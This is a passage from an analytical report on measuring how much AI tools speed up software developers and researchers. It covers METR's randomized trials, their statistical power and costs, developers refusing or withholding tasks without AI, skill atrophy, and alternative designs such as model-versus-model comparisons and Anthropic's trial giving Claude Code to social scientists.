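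Samples are often even smaller in studies of AI and biological risks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory trials with 8 and 10 participants, and describes the larger one as underpowered. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) defends a looser approach to sample size because such studies aim to describe how people use AI and where they fail, not to test a hypothesis. It still favors larger studies, which are more likely to capture the important interactions. This argument partly applies to productivity trials, since the recordings of sixteen developers revealed a good deal about why AI slowed them down. But a warning depends on the size of a change, which description cannot provide. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks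 researchers to state what their experiment does and does not have the power to show. Productivity trials could adopt the same rule at no extra cost.

### Estimates for subgroups

People who worry about AI research acceleration care less about the average developer than about the most advanced users and the tasks where AI helps most. Trials measure these much less precisely than the average effect. If a trial divides its tasks into two equal subgroups, each subgroup's standard error is √2 times the whole trial's, and the standard error of the difference between them is twice the whole trial's. Detecting a difference between subgroups therefore takes four times as many tasks as detecting an average effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large.

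Google's trial fits this rule closely. AI appeared to help engineers who coded five or more hours a day more than it helped the others, by 0.29 on the logarithmic scale. The standard error of that difference was also 0.29, about twice the 0.14 for the main effect, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Paradis and colleagues say that testing such differences would take a much larger sample.

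Estimates for subgroups of tasks and for individual developers can be tempting. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, reanalyzed the published data from METR's second trial and estimated that AI cut working time by 6% overall. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer who appeared to benefit most, it was 25%.

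The pattern is plausible, because METR's first trial also found better results where developers expected more help. But TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others, partly because it produced a larger difference, and reported no measure of uncertainty. The gap between 5% and 12% is about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, and its standard error would be about 0.09 even if all 800 tasks were independent and were split evenly by the threshold. A gap this size would often appear by chance if AI helped equally with both kinds of task.

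The figure for the best developer is a poor guide to what a skilled user gains, because it is the highest of 57 noisy estimates. With about 14 tasks each, one developer's estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.33. Even if AI saved everyone the same 7%, a simple comparison would typically show a saving of more than 50% for the luckiest developer. TFD's highest estimate was only 25% because its model pulls extreme estimates towards the average, but this adjustment does not make the highest estimate reliable.

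TFD then combined the two subgroup results to guess what the trial would have found if half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing from it. The result was a 20% saving, more than three times the overall estimate. The post presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards large effects. But a warning based on the 20% figure would depend almost entirely on the least reliable numbers in the data.

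### What a trial costs

Neither METR nor Google appears to have published the total cost of its trial, and the same seems true of comparable trials. The paper by Becker and colleagues gives enough detail to roughly estimate the cost of METR's first trial. The 143 hours of labeled video were 29% of the time developers spent, which implies about 493 hours of work.

| Item | Basis | Approximate cost |
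|---|---|---|
| Developers' work on tasks | 493 hours at $150 | $74,000 |
| Developers' time on calls, interviews and listing tasks | 16 people, under 5 hours each, at $150 | up to $12,000 |
| Labeling video | 143 hours, assuming two hours of labor per hour of video at $30 | $9,000 |
| Staff time for design, recruiting, support and analysis | assumed to total one person-year | $200,000 |

The last two rows are based on guesses about time and wages, and the table omits smaller items such as software subscriptions and pay for the three developers whose work METR discarded. Still, staff time was probably the largest cost. The paper has four authors and thanks fifteen other people for help with data collection, technical support and operations. A trial with 100 tasks would need much of the same staff work as one with 500, so a very small trial costs more per task.

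Recruiting also took effort. METR searched the 250 most popular GitHub projects, and others tagged as related to AI, for contributors active in the previous three months. It found one usable developer for every three who filled in the first survey. Besides the introductory call, each usable developer usually had one to four 15-minute check-ins and an exit interview of up to an hour.

Reviewing the recordings was so slow that METR had people label the shortest videos first and never finished the rest. The labelers had to be programmers who could tell what a developer was doing, and METR checked a tenth of their work and offered $250 bonuses for accuracy. An organization that wanted only the time ratio could skip most of the labeling and check a small sample for cheating, which in early 2025 would have shown that AI slowed developers down but not why.

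A trial able to detect a 10% shift would cost far more. At two hours each, 2,650 tasks would take 5,300 hours and cost $795,000 in pay. At METR's rate of about 15 tasks per developer, the trial would need about 170 developers, chosen from perhaps 550 applicants. Paying for their time on calls and interviews could add almost $130,000. Measuring a change takes two such trials, so participants' pay alone would come to about $1.8 million.

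METR cut pay from $150 an hour in its first trial to $50 in its second. If the second trial's 800 tasks also averaged two hours, they would have cost about $80,000, roughly the same as the first trial for more than three times as many tasks. METR thinks the lower rate probably affected who took part, and is considering higher pay for future experiments.

Running the AI models is a smaller expense, but no longer a trivial one. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on a widely used set of benchmarks. If each of 123 AI tasks in a trial needed ten runs at that price, the bill would be about $33,000. A two-hour task in the control group costs $300 in pay, about as much as eleven of those runs.

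### Longer tasks

METR asked for tasks of two hours or less when the best models could do about an hour of skilled human work on their own. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. A trial limited to two-hour tasks will increasingly miss the work where AI makes the most difference, but longer tasks are expensive because people in the control group have to do all the work themselves.

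With 246 tasks split evenly, the control group does 123. At $150 an hour, those tasks cost about $37,000 if they take two hours each and about $498,000 if they take 27 hours each. The AI group's cost rises more slowly if AI saves time, so the control group takes up a growing share of the budget. If AI halves the time, assigning fewer tasks to the control group reduces total pay by at most about 3% for the same precision.

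In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) makes a similar calculation for benchmarks, which also need people to do the tasks without AI. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers to do it, since some would have to leave their jobs.

Even a 27-hour task is a problem for volunteers with other commitments. In its first trial, METR asked each developer for at least 20 hours and planned to fund around 40 hours each, enough for only one 27-hour task. A trial with 246 such tasks would therefore need 246 developers instead of 16, and at $750 each, their calls and interviews could cost another $185,000. With only one task per person, randomizing tasks is the same as randomizing developers, so forecasts have to correct for differences in skill as well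 as in task difficulty.

The cost depends heavily on the size of the effect. If AI halves the time that 27-hour tasks take, and σ is still about 0.62, a trial needs only about 25 tasks to detect the effect. Participants' pay would then be about $76,000, almost the same as for METR's first trial. Detecting a 10% shift would still take 2,650 tasks in each trial, and the control group in one trial alone would cost about $5.4 million.

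An AI company could run the same trial on its own staff for much less, because it already pays them and needs the work done anyway. Its main cost would be paying for the extra hours staff spend working without AI. If AI halves the time on tasks that take 27 hours without it, doing 123 of them without AI takes about 1,660 extra hours, or roughly ten months of one engineer's work.

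## Keeping a control group when developers will not work without AI

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, included ten developers from the first trial and 47 new recruits from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The procedure was much the same, but METR now paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150, and open-source developers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task from a written request.

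*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal and thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were often missing.

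When METR tried to repeat its study, it collected more than three times as many tasks as in its first trial, but they were not a fair sample of the work that developers were doing. Some press coverage overstated this failure. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* said that METR "could not" repeat the study because developers refused to take part.

### Chance error and missing data

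The rise in uplift among returning developers was just large enough to be statistically significant. It was 0.372 on the logarithmic scale, about 2.3 times its standard error of about 0.164. A change at least that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. These calculations treat the two trials as independent, which they were not fully, since ten people took part in both.

The time savings of the returning developers and the new recruits differ by only about one standard error, which chance easily explains. Still, it is a little surprising that the new recruits saved less. They had more small, new projects, and Becker and colleagues had suggested after the first trial that AI might help more on those. If the difference is real, the developers with the most to gain from AI may have chosen not to join.

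Missing data is the more serious problem because a larger trial does not reduce it. More tasks would narrow the confidence interval, but the trial would still estimate the effect only for tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI. The published intervals do not account for this.

### Refusal, withholding, abandonment and lost time

METR found that more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep participants. One participant had already said after the first trial that they were unlikely to join another for this reason. Refusal probably makes AI look less useful than it is, because the developers who refuse expect the most from it. However, the first trial showed that high expectations do not prove large benefits. In the second trial, TFD estimated a larger time saving on tasks where developers had forecast that AI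 would save at least an hour, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The task data don't include developers who refuse to take part, so organizers have to record how many people they approached, how many declined and why, and how heavily those people already used AI.

Withholding tasks is harder to notice because the developer stays in the trial. When METR surveyed participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Withholding also biases the estimated benefit of AI downwards. Checking whether the AI and no-AI groups are balanced would not reveal the problem, since METR still assigned the submitted tasks at random. Developers' forecasts are a better clue. If the time savings they predict for submitted tasks stay flat while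 models improve, they may be holding back the tasks that AI speeds up most.

Other developers submitted tasks and then abandoned them when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. This damages the comparison because the two groups of tasks are no longer equally hard. If developers give up on the tasks that prove slowest by hand, the remaining control tasks will be quicker, and AI will look less useful than it is. Adjusting for forecasts helps only with difficulty that the developer foresaw. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, so that person's AI tasks have no counterpart in the control group. They could bias the result either way, depending on how fast the developer works.

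Researchers can at least detect abandoned tasks by comparing completion rates with and without AI. In the first trial, developers failed to finish 7 no-AI tasks and 6 AI tasks, and those who left no tasks unfinished were still 21% slower with AI. Developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, most often because the work proved too hard. Becker and colleagues reviewed these tasks and found no sign that developers dropped them because of the ban on AI.

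The last failure is that task time is hard to measure in the AI group. Developers often work on something unrelated while an agent runs, and some told METR they found it hard to say how long the original task took. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand. With AI, the agent also needs two hours, but the developer gives it only 30 minutes of attention. Logging the full two hours shows no speedup, while logging only the 30 minutes shows 4x. The first method understates the benefit when the other work is useful, and the second overstates it if the developer leaves out time lost switching between tasks. Screen recordings could reveal the overlap, as could logged hours that add up to more than the developer worked.

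METR considered abandonment and poor time records less severe than refusal and withholding. It also heard that the quality of finished work sometimes differed between the two groups, such as in how much documentation or testing developers added. Comparing only completion times does not measure these differences.

### How much a few missing tasks can hide

A hypothetical example shows how much withholding can distort an estimate. A group of developers has 100 tasks, and AI's effect varies widely from task to task. A year later, the models are better.

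| Kind of task | Number | Time ratio now | Time ratio a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicate changes to familiar code | 40 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Routine fixes | 30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Self-contained new features | 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Work an agent can do almost alone | 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Averaging the logarithms, as METR's regression does, gives a true speedup of 1.44x now and 2.44x a year later. Suppose some developers withhold every task on which AI would at least halve the time, and the trial has no other error, including chance error.

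| Developers who withhold such tasks | Estimated speedup now | Estimated speedup a year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44x | 2.44x |
| 40% | 1.28x | 2.07x |
| 80% | not calculated | 1.50x |
| All | 0.99x | 1.11x |

If every developer withholds these tasks, the trial shows no benefit now, although the true speedup is 1.44x. It could also never show a speedup of 2x or more, however good the models became, because developers would withhold every task with that much speedup.

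METR thought that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. In the example, the estimate is much closer to the truth when 40% of developers withhold tasks than when all of them do. If the share stays at 40%, the trials show a 62% rise over the year, close to the true 70%. A warning signal mainly has to detect change, so a stable bias is tolerable.

METR warned that selection will get worse as models improve and developers expect more of them. If the share of developers who withhold tasks grows from 40% to 80%, the estimates rise only from 1.28x to 1.50x, or 18%. Two trials the size of METR's first would probably miss that increase, since they can reliably detect only rises of about 37% or more. The missing minority are also probably the most active AI users, whom METR thought might be of most interest.

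These figures describe time saved, which can overstate how much more a developer achieves. In a separate note, METR (2026) distinguishes between the tasks people would do without AI ("old tasks") and those they choose once they have it ("new tasks"). Under simplifying assumptions,

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

For example, suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour but doesn't speed up the documents. The work she used to do in a day now takes 4.8 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.67x. If she still splits her day evenly, she now produces four documents and four code changes, which would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 3x. If the value of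 her work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, the uplift in value is about 2.24x.

METR thinks the tasks in both its trials probably fell somewhere between the two kinds, because developers chose them without knowing whether they could use AI. A 20-hour task that AI finishes in two is a tenfold gain only if the developer would otherwise have spent 20 hours on it. Some of the withheld tasks may be ones nobody would have attempted without AI. METR's view that its estimates are probably lower bounds is therefore better supported for time saved than for the value of what developers produce.

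### The effect of lower pay

METR cut developers' pay by two thirds, to $50 an hour, while agents were becoming popular. Developers may have refused to work without AI because they now depended on it or because the pay was too low. The two possible causes are confounded, so their effects cannot be separated using this data. METR concluded from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main reason and that lower pay had probably contributed.

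The two causes also interact. If a developer needs one hour for a task with AI and two without, a no-AI assignment adds an hour of work, for which METR pays $50. An experienced programmer might accept that hour for $150 but refuse it for $50. As AI improves, each no-AI task requires more extra hours, so a study that pays a fixed hourly rate may lose more developers every year.

Pay also complicates the comparison between the two trials. The ten developers who returned accepted a third of their former rate, and they may gain more or less from AI than the six who did not return. An organizer could measure the effect of pay by randomly offering recruits different rates. If as many refuse at $150 as at $50, pay is probably not the reason, and raising it would waste money.

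METR's 2026 survey of technical workers gives a rough idea of what it might cost to persuade developers to work without AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. For someone earning $150,000 a year, that is about $3,600. METR considers this weak evidence. It had an AI model guess respondents' salaries from their employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. Employees also don't receive most of the value of their extra output, so their answers may be a poor measure of productivity. METR suggests repeating the question with real stakes, by taking away some respondents' AI access for a month.

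### What statistical analysis can rescue

The standard way to handle participants who break the rules is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every task in the group it was randomly assigned to. A no-AI task stays in the no-AI group even if the developer secretly used AI on it. Moving it would undo the randomization, because developers probably cheat more on some kinds of task than on others. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would also have kept the developer whose work METR discarded from its first trial for widespread cheating.

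This method measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. In the labeled recordings from the first trial, developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it and 6% of those that did not. The assignment therefore changed whether they used AI on about 78% of tasks. Dividing the measured effect of 0.174 by 0.78 gives 0.22, or a 25% increase in time on those tasks instead of 19%. This assumes that the assignment affected working time only through AI use.

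Intention-to-treat analysis needs a result for every assigned task, but an abandoned task has no finishing time. Bounds can partly solve this by showing how much the answer depends on the missing data. Becker and colleagues used them for 27 tasks that other contributors had not reviewed by the end of the first trial, so the time for later repairs was unknown. They assumed an hour of repairs for each of these tasks in one group and none in the other, then swapped the two. The slowdown was 14% one way and 23% the other, so the missing repairs could not have caused it. This worked well because repairs were short, averaging 15 minutes or less.

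The effect of AI is harder to bound for whole tasks. Suppose developers finish 95% of their AI tasks but only 80% of their no-AI tasks, and that a ban on AI never makes anyone more likely to finish. Developers would then have abandoned about 16% of the finished AI tasks without AI, but nobody knows which ones. Removing the slowest 16% of AI tasks gives an upper bound on the time saving, and removing the fastest 16% gives a lower bound. If log working times are normally distributed with the same spread as in METR's first trial, each removal shifts the estimated effect on log time by about 0.18. An estimated time saving of 18% would become a range from 2% to 31%, before allowing for chance.

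Withheld tasks never reached the draw, so the only way to include them is to assume how many there are and how much AI would speed them up. If *q* is the share of tasks missing, then on the logarithmic scale

$$\text{average effect} = (1 - q) \times \text{effect in the trial} + q \times \text{effect on missing tasks}$$

TFD estimated a 6% time saving across METR's published data, a speedup of about 1.06x. If 20% of tasks are missing from the data and AI speeds those up by between 1x and 10x, the overall speedup is between 1.05x and 1.67x. If half are missing, the range is 1.03x to 3.3x. TFD's rough correction, a 20% saving (1.25x), is well inside both ranges, but there is no strong reason in the data to prefer it to other values in those ranges.

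An organizer could at least measure *q* by asking developers to list all their upcoming work, including tasks they won't submit, and to forecast how long each would take with and without AI. This would take a few minutes per task and show whether withholding was growing, but it would not account for developers who never joined the trial.

### Whether developers without AI still show the pre-AI baseline

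Even if every developer agreed to take part and finished every task, the control group might be a poor guide to how people worked before AI, because its members have become used to having it. Becker and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers' unaided skills might atrophy as they relied more on AI. A trial would then show a larger speedup partly because the control group had become slower.

The effect can appear quickly on simple tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants. Some worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the others had no AI. The experimenters then removed the AI without warning, and everyone attempted the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so skipping measured how readily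 they gave up.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had just lost AI solved significantly fewer problems. They also skipped more, though the difference in the second experiment could easily be due to chance.

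The first experiment also lost participants unevenly. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could pass without being able to do fractions. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, leaving more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before giving anyone AI, and exclusion rates were about equal. They also gave the control group a sidebar and later removed it. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, so uneven exclusions may have caused much of the original gap.

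In the second experiment, the decline was concentrated among the 61% of participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting fast answers changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

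These experiments differ greatly from professional programming. Participants used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the final test immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts for hours or grows over months. Their pay did not depend on their answers. METR's developers, by contrast, had years of practice without AI and were working on projects they cared about. The experiments make a slower control group plausible, but they cannot show how much slower it would be.

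Even a modest decline in developers' speed without AI would distort a warning signal. If developers work at the same speed with AI in two successive trials but take 10% longer without it in the second, the measured speedup rises by 10%. A reader might mistake this for faster research, even though nobody is working faster. Refusal and withholding bias the measured speedup in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out.

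Today's developers are the right control group for estimating how much output a company would lose if its AI failed tomorrow, even if using AI has eroded their skills. But measuring how much faster research has become since before AI requires people who still work as they did then, and they are getting harder to find. METR's November 2026 pilot avoided asking anyone to work without AI by comparing two AI models.

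## Trials that do without an AI-free group

In February 2026, METR judged the data from its second trial unreliable and listed six other ways to study how AI affects developers. Three of them (observational data, questionnaires and tests of AI agents) do not randomly assign people or tasks. The other three are experiments: shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay; trials that give everyone a fixed task; and trials that randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing.

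A developer who would refuse to do half her work without AI for several months might agree to a one-week trial at $150 an hour. METR expects that better compliance would reduce the selection problems. However, going back to that rate from $50 would triple participants' pay, and few long tasks would fit into a week. Developers could also withhold tasks more easily, by putting off the ones that suit AI until the following week.

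Fixed tasks stop developers from withholding tasks, since the organizers choose the work. But fixed tasks are less realistic, because they usually involve code that is new to the participants. In METR's first trial, developers knew their own projects well, which was one likely reason that AI slowed them down. People also remember how they solved a problem, so each participant can attempt a given task only once.

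METR expects randomizing by developer instead of by task to reduce selection among tasks. It also expects more selection among developers and lower statistical power. Developers who would accept losing AI on randomly chosen tasks may not accept the risk of losing it for the whole trial. But those who have AI for everything can reorganize their work around it, so this design can capture changes in what people choose to do.

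All three designs can still require some people to work without AI. This is easy to avoid with fixed tasks, because two groups can do the same task, each with a different model.

### METR's pilot with two models

Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud described a METR pilot without an AI-free group in a research note on November 30, 2026. The pilot randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is extra training to adapt an existing AI model to a particular use, and faster scripts let researchers run more experiments on the same computers.

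The task is similar in form to those in RE-Bench, an earlier METR test with seven AI research problems. *AI R&D Evaluation Report* explains that people and AI agents taking that test each receive a working but imperfect solution, a machine with one to six high-end graphics processors, and a way to score their progress. Such tasks have no point at which they are complete, so the experimenters can set a fixed time and compare how much progress people make.

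People using Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 8 / 4.4, or 1.8x. Suppose the script originally took 60 minutes to run, and the Opus group cut that to 20 minutes after eight hours. The Fable group would have reached 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, and perhaps 15 by the end. Its final script would then run 1.33x as fast as the Opus group's, but the speedup in reaching the same result would be 1.8x. The 1.8x figure is more useful for tracking research speed, but it depends on the result chosen for the comparison. Early improvements are often easy, so the two groups might have been much closer after one hour.

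Counting only active human time avoids the timing problem in METR's second trial, where developers did other work while an agent ran. It also means the 1.8x is a saving in human attention. If participants with Fable 5 left it running alone for longer, they might have saved much less calendar time, or used more computing power.

METR warns that its research notes are unpolished, get less review than its main research posts and do not necessarily reflect the whole organization's views. The pilot also covered only one task, with a goal that a computer can measure. A better model might help much less with choosing which experiment to run or deciding whether a surprising result is real.

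Even a large speedup takes many participants to estimate precisely. If participants varied as much as the engineers in Google's trial, who also all did the same task, a trial would need about 43 of them to have 80% power to detect a true 1.8x speedup. Even then, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2x to 2.7x. With 12 participants, it would run from about 0.8x to 3.9x.

Comparing two models directly still takes far fewer tasks to detect a change than running a separate trial of each against no AI. With variation like that in METR's first trial, a direct comparison needs about 1,330 tasks to detect a 10% shift, a quarter of the total for the two separate trials. It also means that nobody has to do the longest tasks without AI.

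### A larger comparison on ordinary work

A US government order created something close to a trial of Fable 5 on developers' own projects. It suspended access to the model for 19 days from June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, tracked the pull requests (proposed code changes) of 297 of these users and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5.

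Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied developers who upgraded from one Claude model to the next at other times in 2026. In the week after upgrading, they had 2.4% more pull requests merged than developers who did not switch (interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more).

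These results measure something different from METR's 1.8x, so they don't necessarily contradict it. Fable users were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged before the model came out, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who opened them and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so a merge is weak evidence that the code was good.

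The weekly counts are stronger evidence. If developers had become 1.8x as fast and used all the time saved to produce more of the same work, the count would have risen by 80%. None of the upgrades appears to have raised it by nearly that much. Developers might instead have made larger changes, attempted harder ones or stopped work earlier, and a week may be too short for them to change their habits. Hua's upgrade results are also less reliable than a trial because developers chose when to switch. Still, they are a reason not to apply a speedup measured on one optimization task to software work in general.

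### Multiplying comparisons into a chain

A trial that compares two models doesn't show how much the older one was already helping. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on METR's task, Fable 5 made them 3.6x as fast as they would be without AI. But if Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.84x their speed without AI, as older tools did in METR's first trial, Fable 5 made them only 1.5x as fast.

A series of comparisons can at least track how the total changes. Suppose one trial compares model B with model A, the next compares C with B, and so on. Multiplying the speedups gives the newest model's advantage over the first:

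$$\frac{\text{speed with D}}{\text{speed with A}} = \frac{\text{speed with B}}{\text{speed with A}} \times \frac{\text{speed with C}}{\text{speed with B}} \times \frac{\text{speed with D}}{\text{speed with C}}$$

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the trials are independent and each link has a standard error of *s* on the logarithmic scale, their variances add up, so the standard error after *k* links is

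$$\mathrm{SE}_k = s\sqrt{k}$$

The table assumes that every new model makes people 1.3x as fast as the last one did, and that each trial is as precise as METR's first, with a standard error of 0.079.

| Links in the chain | True total speedup | Typical 95% interval | Overstatement if every link is 5% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3x | 1.1x to 1.5x | 5% |
| 4 | 2.9x | 2.1x to 3.9x | 22% |
| 9 | 10.6x | 6.7x to 16.9x | 55% |

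The total speedup grows faster than its chance error, so a long chain can easily show that people have become faster, even though its estimate of how much is less precise. Bias is more dangerous because it grows with the number of links rather than with the square root of that number, and a 5% bias would be hard to notice in any single trial.

Chance differences between participants may also explain only part of the error. The LessWrong post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much results might vary if other researchers repeated METR's first trial. If the true effect varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, 95% of results would fall between a 55% reduction in time and a 193% increase, a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. If every link varied that much, a four-link chain could easily be wrong by a factor of six.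 Trials that reuse the same task and recruit similar people should vary less, which is a good reason to keep the method fixed.

Organizers could reduce the chance error by reusing the people who worked with model B in the first trial as the comparison group for model C. That group's results then cancel out when the links are multiplied, so only the groups using the oldest and newest models affect the total, and its standard error no longer grows. Each new model also needs only one new group of participants. But this gives up much of the benefit of randomization, because the groups being compared are recruited at different times and may differ in skill or experience with AI.

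The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a similar design, in which engineers repeat a fixed set of tasks with each new model. It estimates that 50 tasks averaging an hour each would cost about $10,000 per model. With one engineer per task and variation like that in Google's trial, a comparison of two models could reliably detect only speedups of about 1.47x or more. Using three engineers per task would lower that threshold to about 1.25x and raise the cost to roughly $30,000 per model. Experts in AI research might cost ten times as much.

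A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy, and replacing it can make the chain misleading. Suppose the first trial uses a programming task, which people finish twice as fast with model B as with model A. The next trial uses data analysis, which people finish twice as fast with model C as with model B. Multiplying the two results gives a fourfold speedup. But if B brought no improvement in data analysis and C brought none in programming, people have become only twice as fast at either. To avoid this, organizers could run old and new tasks side by side for at least one pair of models. Keeping the old tasks forever can also mislead, since METR has shown that the gain on work people used to do can differ greatly from the gain on work they choose once they have AI.

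To measure total uplift, the chain also needs a first link that compares work done with AI to work done without it. The post proposes using estimates for the unaided work, such as 80 hours for a programmer in 2022 to write a basic JavaScript interpreter. Any error in those estimates would carry over into every later total. Timing people without AI today could also mislead, because they may have lost some of their unaided speed. Another LessWrong post, *Cyborg evals*, imagines a task that took people eight hours without AI in 2024 and takes them 20 hours now. Using the newer time would make total uplift look 2.5 times as large. These errors matter less for a warning signal, because the later links show whether uplift is rising even if the first link is wrong.

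### Giving AI to people who have not adopted it

A trial can also avoid taking AI away from anyone by recruiting people who don't yet use it and giving it to some of them at random. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports one that began in March 2026. The researchers gave 400 quantitative social scientists free access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compared them with a control group over six months.

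*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic recruited 1,208 researchers in the US and Canada and set aside 248 who already used coding agents. Anthropic randomly chose 400 of the remaining 960 to receive a two-month subscription worth about $200, and the other 560 received nothing. About 80% of each group answered the final survey, so the trial largely avoided the loss of participants that damaged METR's second trial.

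The researchers with free access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They submitted or posted an estimated 3.5% more papers, but the interval ran from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more, so the trial found no clear increase. An automated grader rated the two groups' papers about equally good. Six months is short for academic publishing, so some of the extra projects may still become papers.

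Anthropic sells the product it was testing, supplied the accounts and published the results. The grader was also one of its models. Registering the outcomes in advance made it harder to report only the flattering ones, and the lack of extra papers does little to promote the product. Self-reporting is a more specific concern. Participants reported their own output, and they knew which group they were in because Lyttelton and Wilmers, who recruited on behalf of a team at MIT, had told them that they might randomly receive Claude Code. Someone with a free account might count a half-formed idea as a new project more readily than someone without one, though there is less room for interpretation in counting submitted papers.

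The main weakness of this design is that the two groups may use AI almost equally. Among people given Claude Code, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The shares were 34% and 25% for cleaning data, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks, which test whether a result survives different assumptions. Many people with free access did not use it for these tasks, and many in the control group found AI tools elsewhere.

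This dilutes the measured effect. If access matters only because it leads more people to use AI, and *d* is the difference in the share who use it, then

$$\text{effect of access} = d \times \text{effect of use}$$

The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so halving the difference in use means recruiting four times as many people.

| Difference in use | Percentage points | Sample needed, relative to a difference of 100 points |
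|---|---|---|
| AI use in METR's first trial | 78 | 1.6 times |
| Fable 5 use in Hua's study | 54 | 3.5 times |
| AI for robustness checks in Anthropic's trial | 11 | 83 times |
| AI for analysis in Anthropic's trial | 7 | 204 times |

By the last of these measures, Anthropic's 960 researchers provide about as much information as five would in a trial where everyone in one group used AI for analysis and nobody in the other did. Dividing the interval for papers by 0.07 puts the effect of using AI anywhere from a 91% fall in papers to a 207% rise.

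The same division gives an implausible result for new projects. If the 14% increase came entirely from the extra 7% of people who used AI for analysis, those people must have started three times as many projects as they otherwise would have. Access probably also helped people who already used AI, for example by moving them from a chatbot to an agent that could run the analysis itself. The 7-point gap would then understate the real difference in AI use between the groups, and the effect would be less diluted than the gap suggests. Chance and inflated self-reports may also account for part of the increase.

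Organizers could widen the gap in AI use between the groups by training people to use the tool and paying for access throughout the trial. In Anthropic's trial, free access lasted only two of the six months. Afterwards, 31% of recipients paid for the subscription themselves, but so did 14% of the control group. Organizers have less control over adoption in general. Anthropic found that regular use of coding agents among the social scientists it surveyed doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October. A later trial would have fewer people to recruit, and its control group might start using AI even faster.

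### Late adopters and AI researchers

People who had not adopted coding agents by March 2026 were an unusual group. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents...* reports that economists were the most frequent users among social scientists, at 39%. Researchers with typically male names were over twice as likely to use coding agents as those with typically female names, even in the same field and at the same career stage. Anthropic separately followed 248 early adopters, who started 24% more projects and posted 27% more papers than the others. These differences suggest that results from late adopters may not apply to everyone else, but they don't show that AI helped early adopters more, since productive people may adopt new tools sooner.

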